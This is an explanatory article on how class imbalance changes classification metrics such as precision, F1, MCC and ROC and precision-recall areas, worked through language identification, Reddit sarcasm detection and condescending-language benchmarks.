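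Choosing between two comments is easier than labelling one. How much easier depends on how the scores are distributed. The usual assumption is the equal-variance normal model, in which the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for sarcastic comments is higher by a distance d. A cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies a share Φ(d/2) of each class correctly, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 requires d/2 to be 0.84, so d is 1.68. In a pair with one sarcastic comment and one that is not, the difference between the scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because both scores vary. The sarcastic comment therefore scores higher in a share Φ(d/√2) of pairs, which is Φ(1.19), or 0.88.

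Model A, with its balanced accuracy of 0.80, would thus choose correctly in about 88 per cent of random pairs without being any better at recognizing sarcasm. The same calculation for model C, from its recall of 0.40 and false-positive rate of 0.022, gives a d of 1.76 and a paired accuracy of 0.89, although its balanced accuracy is only 0.69. Under the normal model, A and C are about equally good at telling the classes apart, and C has a stricter threshold for a yes. A paired test is a good way to compare how well models separate the classes, but it doesn't show a moderator how many comments either model would flag.

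Pairs of near-identical comments need a different calculation because their scores tend to rise and fall together, so much of the variation cancels out when the model compares them. If the close imitations halve d to 0.84 and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.71. The model would still choose correctly in 88 per cent of pairs, although no single cut-off could give it a balanced accuracy above 0.66 on the same comments. Accuracy on matched pairs is therefore not the area under the ROC curve, and nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it.

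### Converting precision to another mix

If a paper reports recall r and the false-positive rate f on a balanced version, van Rijsbergen's formula, πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), gives the precision at any prevalence π. The calculation is easier with odds, because the ratio of positives to negatives among flagged items is the ratio among all items multiplied by r/f. For model A, r/f is 4. With equal classes, it flags four sarcastic comments for every ordinary one, so its precision is 0.80. With one sarcastic comment for every nine ordinary ones, it flags four sarcastic comments for every nine ordinary ones, so its precision is 4/13, or 0.31.

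Any error in f carries over into the result. Two standard errors either side of model A's false-positive rate run from 0.12 to 0.28 if the test has 100 negatives, so its precision at 10 per cent prevalence could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.43. With all 900 negatives, the range is 0.28 to 0.34. (Both ranges treat recall as exact.)

The errors matter far more when positives are extremely rare. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that searches the web for text in an uncommon language. On a development set with equal amounts of text in each language, the program has a precision and recall of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If the web has 100 billion pages and 10,000 are in the target language, the program finds 9,900 of them but also flags about 10 million other pages. Fewer than one flagged page in a thousand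 is in the right language, and F1 is 0.002.

The precision of 99 per cent was correct for the development set. These rates would give that precision with about 100 equally common languages, where there are 99 other sentences for every one in the target language. On the web, the ratio is 10 million to one. A flagged page is still about 9,900 times as likely to be in the target language as a page picked at random, but the odds for a random page are only one in 10 million.

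For half of the flagged pages to be flagged correctly, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10 million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher would take about 30 million pages in other languages, far more than an ordinary test set contains, even if the program flagged none of them. A balanced test set with a few thousand negatives might easily give the same result for a program that is good enough for the web and one with a false-positive rate a thousand times too high.

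Caswell and colleagues had this problem with a model they trained to identify 224 languages. Its median F1 on held-out test data was 96.8 per cent, but when they ran it on a crawl of about 100 billion documents, they found the text it collected for most of the languages too noisy to use. In many of the less common languages, reviewers judged only about 5 per cent of the text to be correctly labelled.

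Even with the right prevalence, the conversion formula would have given too high a precision for some languages, because the web contained negatives that the clean test data did not. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that used "essay" at least three times, a word whose letter sequences are common in Oromo. Most of the text labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, but the model had been trained on those languages only in Cyrillic. Only Cherokee is written in the Cherokee script, so a model can get a perfect F1 for it in testing, but people online also use its characters as decorative substitutes for Latin letters.

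The formula is valid only if the negatives in the test resemble those the model will be used on. When there are several kinds of negative, as in language identification, their proportions matter too. Nigerian Pidgin is close enough to English that programs often confuse them, and English is very common on the web. A false-positive rate averaged over hundreds of equally represented languages would hide this confusion. Caswell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report false-positive rates alongside precision and recall, ideally for major languages such as English. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) follows part of this advice by comparing language identifiers on both F1 and false-positive rate.

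The same caution applies to model A. If someone measured its false-positive rate only on lookalikes, at 0.60, the formula would give a precision of 0.13 at 10 per cent prevalence, less than half the true value of 0.31. Using only very easy negatives would overestimate precision.

The moderator can partly check her assumptions without new labels. Opitz notes that precision equals recall times prevalence divided by the flag rate, and anyone can measure the flag rate by running the model on new data. At 10 per cent prevalence, model A should flag 26 per cent of comments. If it flags 40 per cent on the moderator's site, then prevalence, recall or the false-positive rate must differ from what she assumed. If she has good reason to trust her figures for prevalence and recall, the model's precision there is 0.08/0.40, or 0.20. That estimate is wrong if recall has also changed, for instance because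 people on her site use sarcasm differently.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A researcher can leave the test set as it is and choose a score that depends less on the class balance. The table compares five scores for the three models on the original benchmark and with classes of equal size.

| Score | A, 10% | A, 50% | B, 10% | B, 50% | C, 10% | C, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
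| F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Balanced accuracy does not change, since it depends only on recall and the false-positive rate. Macro-F1 does change, even though it gives both classes equal weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that the F1 score for each class depends on prevalence.

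MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 on average for a random guesser. Unlike F1, it stays the same if someone makes "not sarcastic" the positive class. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how it relates to Youden's J. With prevalence π and flag rate q,

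MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

Model A has a J of 0.60. On the original benchmark, it flags 26 per cent of comments when only 10 per cent are sarcastic, so the square root is 0.68 and its MCC is 0.41. With equal classes, it flags exactly half, so the square root is 1 and its MCC is 0.60. The square root is above 1 whenever a model's answers are more unevenly split between yes and no than the true labels. This is true of model B at both mixes, so its MCC stays above its J of 0.36. Making the classes equal raises model A's MCC but slightly lowers model C's, so the two swap places under MCC, as they do under F1.

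True negatives make little difference to MCC once they are plentiful, although their inclusion is the usual argument for preferring MCC to F1. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a model with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.900 regardless of the number of true negatives, while its MCC is −0.100 with no true negatives, 0.809 with 100 and 0.899 with 10,000. When positives are rare and the false-positive rate is very low, MCC comes close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, √(precision × recall), and F1 is their harmonic mean. The two scores therefore tend to behave alike on very unbalanced benchmarks.

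### Ranking scores and rare positives

The area under the ROC curve needs no cut-off, and it does not change with prevalence as long as the scores within each class stay the same. The main alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off is lowered. Researchers usually calculate it as average precision, by going down the ranked list and averaging the precision at each positive.

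Suppose a model ranks six comments and the sarcastic ones come first and third. The first ranks above all four ordinary comments and the other above three, so the ROC area is 7/8, or 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first sarcastic comment and 2/3 at the second, for an average precision of 0.83. If we replace each ordinary comment with ten copies, the ROC area is still 0.875. But the second sarcastic comment is now twelfth, so precision there is 2/12 and average precision drops to 0.58.

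Baygin and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They drew scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times. The ROC area was 0.866 in both versions, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower value is better than it looks, because a random ranking would average only 0.011 in the imbalanced version, compared with 0.512 in the balanced one.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject, as a general rule, many researchers' view that precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They use each positive's score in turn as the cut-off. ROC area is one minus the average false-positive rate at those cut-offs. For precision-recall area, they divide each false-positive rate by the flag rate at the same cut-off, average the results, multiply by the share of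 negatives, and subtract from one. The flag rate is tiny near the top of the list, so a false alarm there lowers precision-recall area a great deal.

A model can correct a single mistake by swapping an ordinary comment with the sarcastic one ranked just below it. On the invented benchmark, any such swap raises the ROC area by 1/90,000, but the gain in average precision depends on where the swap happens. A swap between first and second place raises average precision by 0.005, while a swap between places 500 and 501, with 90 sarcastic comments higher up, raises it by less than 0.000004. Which of these improvements matters more depends on the use, so class imbalance alone doesn't settle the choice of metric. A laboratory that can test only the most promising drug candidates cares about the top of the list. In cancer screening, the patients most at risk of being missed are further down. McDermott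 and colleagues recommend precision-recall area for the laboratory and ROC area for screening, and also ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used.

They also warn that precision-recall area can favour some groups of people over others. In a simulation with two groups, 5 per cent of one and 1 per cent of the other were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area mainly helped the group with the higher rate, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking within the other group got worse. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

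The belief seems to have spread largely by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The source cited most often for it had argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative to look at, but had not recommended preferring the area under it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the preference for precision-recall curves to a misinterpretation, based on simulations and a case study in biology.

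When positives are very rare, two classifiers can still have almost the same ROC area but very different precision. For example, two language identifiers might both reach 99 per cent recall, one at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and the other at one in 10 million, and have identical ROC curves from one in 10,000 upwards. Their curves differ only over a width of 0.0001, so their ROC areas can't differ by more than 0.0001. On the web in the earlier example, the first would have a precision of 0.1 per cent and the second about 50 per cent. ROC area is accurate here, but it averages over cut-offs that produce too many false positives to be usable for searching the web.

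### The dispute over which score to report

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* (2020), Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman preferred MCC to F1 and accuracy because it is high only if a model does well in all four cells of the table of results. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argued that it should become the standard measure for yes-or-no classification.

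Their best argument against balanced accuracy is that it can be high despite many false positives. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a medical test finds 100 of 101 sick people and correctly clears 95 per cent of 99,900 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but it wrongly flags 5,000 healthy people, so only about 2 per cent of its positive results are right. Its MCC is 0.136, low enough to signal a problem. Chicco and colleagues point out that a high MCC guarantees high recall, high precision and the equivalents of both for the negative class, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of the four. In this example, precision is the one that is low.

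The test is much better than guesswork, despite its MCC of only 0.136. A positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before, and a negative one almost rules it out, so the test could be a good way to decide who needs further examination. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that J, not MCC, measures how far a classifier is from random guessing.

They also advise against using MCC to compare results from different datasets. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 70 per cent of each class right on a balanced test set, for an MCC of 0.40. Another gets 80 per cent of each class right on a set with 5 per cent positives, but its MCC is only 0.31. The second would beat the first on either dataset. J ranks them correctly, with 0.60 for the second and 0.40 for the first. The same problem arises when comparing results on a natural mix with results on a balanced version, so MCC doesn't fix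 the problem with F1 there.

Opitz judges scores by five properties. A score should never fall because of a right answer or rise because of a wrong one, it should be sensitive to which class an error falls in, it should be an average over classes, it should ignore prevalence, and it should give random guessing a known value. The average of the class recalls, which is balanced accuracy when there are two classes, has all five. MCC has only the sensitivity to classes and the known value for guessing. Opitz objects that a mistake can sometimes raise MCC, but this happens only in tasks with three or more classes. In a yes-or-no task, an extra right answer never lowers MCC and an extra error never raises it. His objection that MCC depends on prevalence does apply to yes-or-no tasks. He also finds that MCC favours models with lopsided answers whatever the true class mix, as it does with model B.

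The behaviour of MCC with very rare events is also disputed. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated forecasts of events with a prevalence from 1 per cent down to one in a million. With moderately good forecasts, the cut-off that maximized MCC rose from 0.53 to 0.99 as the events became rarer, which is close to never raising an alarm. The best cut-off for F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99. This similarity is expected, because the two scores become very similar when positives are rare.

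Whether this is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss and a false alarm each do a fixed amount of harm, a forecaster should demand stronger evidence as the event becomes rarer, because more of the alarms at any given score will be false. Nikolopoulos concedes this but argues that in fields such as bank supervision, missing an event does more harm the rarer it is, roughly in inverse proportion to its prevalence. The best cut-off would then stay the same. ROC area should not depend on prevalence, yet the simulation's ROC area ranged from 0.879 to 0.999 in the same set of forecasts, and the best cut-off for balanced accuracy moved from 0.24 to 0.60. Something besides prevalence probably changed, perhaps by chance, as some samples had only about 20 positives. This makes it hard to know how much of MCC's drift comes from MCC itself.

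Nikolopoulos proposes dividing recall by a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and a constant, with weights that reflect how much false alarms matter to an institution. The score does not depend on prevalence, so neither does the best cut-off. But like balanced accuracy, it barely separates the two imaginary language identifiers, whose scores would differ by only about 0.01 per cent with equal weights.

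Baygin and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. They chose cut-offs for one simulated classifier by several rules and tested them on 2,000 new cases, 10 per cent of them positive. Per 1,000 cases, the cut-off that maximized F1 led to 22 misses and 33.5 false alarms, and the one that maximized J led to 11 misses and 88 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the J cut-off is much better, with errors equivalent to 308 false alarms rather than 473.5. If the two errors are equally bad, the F1 cut-off is better, with 55.5 errors rather than 99. At this prevalence, maximizing J amounts to counting a miss as nine false alarms, so it suits the first case better than the second.

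Researchers can compare models using a score that needs no cut-off, but anyone who then uses a model to answer yes or no still has to choose a cut-off. Canay (2026) notes in *SoftMCC* that changing the cut-off can change which model has the highest MCC, and replaces the yes-or-no answers in the formula with predicted probabilities. On average across 18 unbalanced test settings, the new score ranked models more consistently than the alternatives, but the models chosen with it did no better on the final test.

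The two sides give similar advice on what to publish. Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC by default but say that any single score loses information, because a full description requires recall, the share of negatives correctly classified, and prevalence. Opitz declines to name a best metric and suggests reporting the recall for each class when there are only a few classes. A reader can use those recalls to calculate F1, MCC or precision at whatever class mix is relevant, but can't recover them from a single F1 or MCC.

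All of this assumes that the labels are right. Foody (2023) warns in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that imperfect reference labels and differences in prevalence can make a classifier's measured accuracy very different from its true accuracy. Label errors can distort even balanced accuracy. Suppose annotators recognize every sarcastic comment but also mark 5 per cent of the ordinary ones as sarcastic, and model A flags these mislabelled comments at its usual rate for ordinary comments, 20 per cent. The original benchmark would then have 145 comments labelled sarcastic, 45 of them wrongly. Model A would flag 89 of the 145, so its recall would appear to be 0.61 instead of 0.80, and its balanced accuracy 0.71. On a site where half of all comments really were sarcastic, the same annotators would make its balanced accuracy appear to be 0.79. Discarding or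 reweighting negatives on the original benchmark would not fix this, because the 45 mislabelled comments would still be among the positives.

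## Sarcasm on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of forums on particular topics. Some users end sarcastic comments with "/s" so that nobody takes them literally. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this tag to build a real dataset much like the invented one. They collected 533 million comments and labeled those with the tag as sarcastic. This gave them 1.3 million sarcastic comments, ten times as many as any earlier dataset had. Researchers usually call the dataset SARC, short for Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus.

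Commenters know whether they are being sarcastic, but other people often can't tell. Kolchinski and Potts (2018), in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection*, cite an earlier study of Reddit comments in which human graders needed extra context, such as the commenter's history, roughly 30 per cent of the time. However, commenters tag only a small part of their sarcasm, and their untagged sarcastic comments count as negatives.

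Only 0.25 per cent of the comments in the corpus have the tag, so Khodak and colleagues built their benchmark from threads with at least one tagged reply. This makes positives more common than on Reddit, even in the benchmark's "unbalanced" version.

### Two versions of the politics task

One part of the benchmark comes from r/politics, a forum mostly about American politics. The unbalanced version keeps all the replies in each thread, and the task is to identify the sarcastic ones. The balanced version pairs a reply tagged as sarcastic with an untagged reply to the same comment, and the task is to tell which of the two is sarcastic.

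| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these two replies is sarcastic? | Which replies in this thread are sarcastic? |
| Share of replies with the tag | 50 per cent | 3.06 per cent of all replies |
| Score | Accuracy | Average F1 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 10.2 |
| Word counts | 75.9 | 27.0 |
| Average person | 83.0 | not measured |
| Majority vote of five people | 85.0 | not measured |

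The word-count model is based only on which words a reply contains. Adding counts of neighbouring word pairs raised its accuracy on the balanced version slightly, to 76.5.

The table's two columns use different metrics, class mixes and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that simple methods nearly match people on the balanced version and fail on the unbalanced one. Choosing between two replies is also easier than labelling one, because the model needs no cut-off.

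We can estimate how much of the gap would appear without any change in ability. Under the equal-variance normal model from the previous section, a model that picks the right reply in 75.9 per cent of pairs would classify about 69 per cent of single replies in each class correctly. With 3.06 per cent positives, its F1 over all replies would be 0.12, or 0.18 with the best possible cut-off. The same model could therefore have a respectable score in the first column and a very poor one in the second. The estimate is rough because two replies to the same comment are not independent, and we can't check it against the 27.0, which appears to be a different kind of F1.

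### Averaging F1 over threads

Khodak and colleagues report an "average F1" and treat each thread as one data point. This suggests that they calculated F1 for each thread and averaged the results, although they don't say so explicitly.

The random score of 10.2 supports that reading. Kolchinski and Potts report that only 3.06 per cent of all 309,925 comments in the unbalanced politics data have the tag. At that prevalence, random guessing cannot be expected to beat always answering yes, which has a pooled F1 of 5.9. The random score is therefore too high for pooled counts, unless positives were nearly twice as common in the test threads. The average share of tagged replies within a thread is 23.2 per cent, but this is not the share of all replies. If it were, guessing yes at that rate would give a pooled F1 of about 23, and 10.2 would look too low.

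The two percentages differ because threads vary in size. Suppose one thread has two replies and another has 98, and each has one sarcastic reply. Sarcastic replies make up an average of 25.5 per cent of each thread but 2 per cent of all replies. Always answering yes gets an F1 of 0.67 in the small thread and 0.02 in the large one, for an average of 0.34. Pooling the counts from both threads gives an F1 of 0.04. Forman and Scholz found the same kind of discrepancy between cross-validation folds, but threads differ in size far more than folds usually do.

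If the scores are averages over threads, always answering yes is a much stronger baseline than random guessing. In a thread where a share s of the replies are positive, it gets an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), which is never less than s. Its average over all threads would therefore be at least 23.2, not far below the word-count model's 27.0. If no thread has more than half its replies positive, the average would be at least 30.9, higher than the model's score. The published baseline of 10.2 must come from guessing yes much less often.

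### Sarcasm without a tag

Khodak and colleagues checked the labels by hand on 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments. About 1 per cent of the tagged comments were not sarcastic, and 2.0 per cent of the untagged ones were sarcastic. The second error rate is eight times the share of comments in the corpus that are tagged.

Take 10,000 comments from the raw corpus. About 25 have the tag, and about 200 of the others are sarcastic without one. A perfect detector of sarcasm would flag all 225, and the benchmark would count 200 of those correct answers as false alarms. Its precision would be 25/225, or 0.11, and its F1 would be 50/250, or 0.20. (This ignores the 1 per cent of mistaken tags, which hardly changes the result.)

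In a balanced set of 10,000 comments, about 100 of the 5,000 untagged comments would be sarcastic. The same detector would have a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.99. When it has to choose between two replies, both would be sarcastic in about 2 per cent of pairs. It would have to guess on those pairs, which would lower its accuracy by one percentage point. Mistaken tags would lower it by another half a point.

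The label errors therefore act like a false-positive rate of 0.02 that no sarcasm detector can avoid. With that rate, the general formula for F1 gives the highest expected score a detector can reach at any prevalence. The table also shows this maximum if untagged sarcasm is twice as common as the hand check suggests.

| Test set | Share with the tag | Perfect detector's F1, 2% of untagged comments sarcastic | Same, 4% sarcastic |
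|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 0.25 per cent | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| r/AskReddit, unbalanced | 0.53 per cent | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| r/politics, unbalanced | 3.06 per cent | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Any balanced version | 50 per cent | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The 2.0 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only ten comments out of 500. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent, so the limit on the raw corpus could be between 0.12 and 0.32. The benchmark threads may also contain more untagged sarcasm than the corpus as a whole, since one sarcastic reply may attract others, and that would lower the limits for the two forums. If both replies were sarcastic in 20 per cent of the balanced pairs, even a perfect detector would choose the reply labelled sarcastic only about 90 per cent of the time, and some of the mistakes counted against people would be labelling errors.

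A machine could beat these limits by predicting the tag instead of sarcasm. Kolchinski and Potts point out that authors tend to use the tag when they think readers might otherwise miss the joke, so the task is to find comments that are sarcastic but not obviously so. Authors presumably also differ in how often they use it. Kolchinski and Potts gave a neural network the number of tagged and untagged comments each author had in the training data, and its score rose by 3.3 points on the balanced politics task and by 6.0 points on the unbalanced one. They attribute the gain to some authors being more sarcastic than others, but the counts would be just as useful if authors were equally sarcastic and differed only in how often they used the tag.

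### A misleading comparison with 2017

In the same paper, Kolchinski and Potts report scores of 58.7 to 64.7 on unbalanced politics, above the 27.0 from 2017. Their scores are macro-F1, which also counts the easy non-sarcastic class, so a model that never answers yes already gets 49. The higher scores therefore don't show that performance more than doubled in a year.

We can estimate their models' F1 on the sarcastic class from the macro-F1 scores. Any sensible model here has an F1 of about 0.96 to 0.98 on the common class, so a macro-F1 of 64.7 implies an F1 of around 0.3 on the sarcastic class, and 58.7 implies around 0.2. These scores are pooled, so we can't compare them directly with an average over threads either, but they show no sign of a doubling.

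### Language models on the balanced version

Later researchers mostly used the balanced data. In *Attentional Multi-Reading Sarcasm Detection*, for example, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) trained on 128,541 comments of each class from across Reddit. They also found that an earlier team had not clearly stated which version of SARC it used. On the files that team released, a word-count model got 63 per cent of replies right, whereas Khodak and colleagues' best simple baseline scored 75.8 on the full balanced version. The name "balanced SARC" is therefore not precise enough to identify a test set.

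Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tested 18 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on 3,406 replies from the balanced politics data. They showed each model one reply with the preceding conversation, rather than both replies from a pair, and asked for a yes or no. They tested some models without any examples and others after further training (fine-tuning) on labelled comments from the same dataset.

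Without fine-tuning, several models gave almost the same answer every time. OpenAI's text-curie-001 had an accuracy of 0.501 and an F1 of 0.667, while always answering yes would score 0.500 and 0.667. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always answered no, so it had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.002. The two F1 scores were far apart even though neither model could tell sarcastic replies from ordinary ones.

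Because the classes are the same size, accuracy and F1 together determine recall and the false-positive rate. The last three columns of the table use those rates to estimate what each model's F1 would be if the rates stayed the same on a test set with 3.06 per cent positives, the share in the unbalanced politics data.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, balanced | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 3.06 per cent |
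|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.701 | 0.748 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 0.717 | 0.739 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-13b, fine-tuned | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The June version of GPT-4 labelled nearly half of the non-sarcastic replies as sarcastic. Its F1 on balanced data was still higher than that of the more accurate November version, but the November version scores higher when only 3.06 per cent of replies are sarcastic. At that proportion, the F1 of the best model, Meta's Llama-2-13b, falls from 0.83 to 0.24 even with the same error rates. Its actual score on the unbalanced threads could be higher or lower than 0.24, since replies in long threads may differ from those in the pairs, and a different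 cut-off might work better when sarcasm is rarer.

Gole and Miranskyy describe Llama's accuracy as comparable to average human performance. Its half-point lead over the human average of 83.0 is smaller than the score's standard error of about 0.6 points, and the result is the best of 216 fine-tuning runs. But people had the easier task, because they chose between two replies while Llama judged each reply alone. Under the normal model, someone who picks the right reply in 83 per cent of pairs would get only about 75 per cent of single replies right, and probably fewer if the replies in a pair tend to seem both sarcastic or both sincere. On this evidence, Llama was well ahead of the average person at predicting the tag. It had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples from the same forum, from which it could learn what kinds of comment people tag.

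Some of the model's remaining errors come from the labels. Gole and Miranskyy examined one reply, "ummmm, awesome!", that looks sarcastic. Its author hadn't tagged it as sarcasm, so the benchmark counted the model's yes as a mistake.

Later in 2025, Zhang, Faseeh and colleagues reported a higher score in *Enhancing sarcasm detection on social media*. Their fine-tuned version of BERT had an accuracy and F1 of 0.917, ahead of GPT-3, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They used 650,000 sarcastic and 650,000 ordinary comments from many forums, so the human scores on politics don't apply to their data. If the model is wrong equally often on sarcastic and ordinary comments, its F1 would be about 0.40 on data where 3.06 per cent of comments are sarcastic.

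Newer work doesn't always use SARC. *RAM-SD* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating language-model agents on four other sarcasm datasets, whose test sets range from 138 to 1,042 items. One of them, MUStARD, draws on scenes from television shows, half of which are sarcastic. In iSarcasmEval, a set of English tweets, 21 per cent are sarcastic. Always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.67 on MUStARD and 0.35 on iSarcasmEval.

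Some recent benchmarks contain machine-written sarcasm, which can make them easier for reasons unrelated to class balance. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that language models had near-perfect accuracy on such text but did no better than guessing on real human speech. The models had learned to recognize statistical patterns typical of generated text instead of sarcasm. Balancing the classes does not prevent this, and a high balanced accuracy or MCC on the generated test set would be as misleading as a high F1.

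## Condescending and offensive language

Condescending and offensive comments, like sarcastic ones, are rare in most collections of text. Some researchers who study them report F1 on the positive class, and others report macro-F1. As positives become rarer, one of these scores can rise while the other falls.

### "Don't Patronize Me!"

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) introduced a dataset of news paragraphs that mention vulnerable groups, such as refugees and homeless people. The task is to find the paragraphs that patronize these groups, which writers often do with good intentions. One paragraph labeled as patronizing suggests that families with something to spare "adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty".

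The same researchers used the data for a competition at SemEval-2022, a language-processing workshop. In *SemEval-2022 Task 4*, Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022) explain that two annotators labelled each paragraph as condescending, borderline or neither, and a third settled outright disagreements. Agreement between the two was only 41 per cent, or 61 per cent without the borderline cases. The training data has 993 positives and 9,476 negatives, so 9.5 per cent of the paragraphs are positive. In the test set, 317 of 3,832 paragraphs are positive, or 8.3 per cent, according to Pérez-Almendros (2023), in *Automatic Detection of Patronizing and Condescending Language Towards Vulnerable Communities*. The test set excludes any paragraph that both annotators called borderline, so it is probably easier than the training data.

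*ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2022) reports a macro-F1 of 0.74 for a fine-tuned version of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on a held-out fifth of the training data. This is the average of an F1 of 0.955 on the negatives and 0.526 on the positives. Since 90.5 per cent of the paragraphs were negative, always answering no would score 2 × 0.905 / 1.905, or 0.950, on the negatives, only 0.005 less than T5. The F1 on the positives therefore gives nearly all the information about the system. T5 found 48 per cent of the condescending paragraphs and wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the others.

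Adewumi and colleagues describe all their F1 scores as macro-F1, but the precision and recall printed beside the test scores show that those are F1 on the positive class. One system's positive-class F1 rose slightly, from 0.526 on the development data to 0.541 on the test set. Its reported scores seem to fall steeply, from 0.74 to 0.54, because only the first is macro-F1.

The competition's official metric was F1 on the positive class. The best three of the 77 teams scored 0.651, 0.650 and 0.647, and the organizers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, scored 0.491. The table adds two scores calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column assumes that the error rates would stay the same if the classes were equal in size.

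| System | F1 on the test set | Macro-F1 | F1 with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Always yes | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa baseline | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| T5, official entry | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Best entry | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

T5 beat the baseline in the competition, but with equal classes it would score well below the baseline and about the same as always answering yes. T5 flags few paragraphs, which helps when positives are rare. The winner's F1 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the top three entries are too close to separate with any confidence.

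### Newer results on the same data

In *PclGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a macro-F1 of 0.811 for a language model they built to detect condescension. If their test data had about the same class mix as the official test set, the model's F1 on the positive class was about 0.65, similar to that of the best entry from 2022. They also tested ChatGPT without examples, and its macro-F1 was 0.469, slightly lower than the score for always answering no.

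Two projects from 2026 got lower scores. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, got a positive-class F1 of 0.528 with BERT. Singh (2026), in the student project *Patronising and Condescending Language (PCL) Detection*, got 0.59 with DeBERTa-v3, a newer model of similar design. Neither score is directly comparable with the 0.651 from the competition, because both are on development data that includes the borderline paragraphs, and Singh chose the cut-off on the same data. Both projects used small models, and the strongest language models of 2026 might do much better.

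Two of Xiang and colleagues' models gave the same answer to all or nearly all paragraphs. Their first neural network answered no to every paragraph. When they discarded negatives from the training data until the classes were equal, its F1 was 0.135, below the 0.18 for always answering yes. Its precision was 0.084 and the prevalence was 10 per cent, so flagging paragraphs at random would have been at least as precise. They then added nine copies of each condescending paragraph to BERT's training data, with one word removed from each copy. BERT found every condescending paragraph in the development set, but it flagged nearly all of the 1,046 paragraphs, and its F1 was 0.187.

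Prevalence can affect a comparison between topics within one test set. In Singh's results, the model had an F1 of 0.71 on paragraphs with the keyword "in need" and 0.33 on those with "immigrant". Singh attributes the low score to the small number of positive examples about immigrants in the training data. But "immigrant" paragraphs are also condescending much less often in the development data, which lowers F1 even if the model is equally good at both topics.

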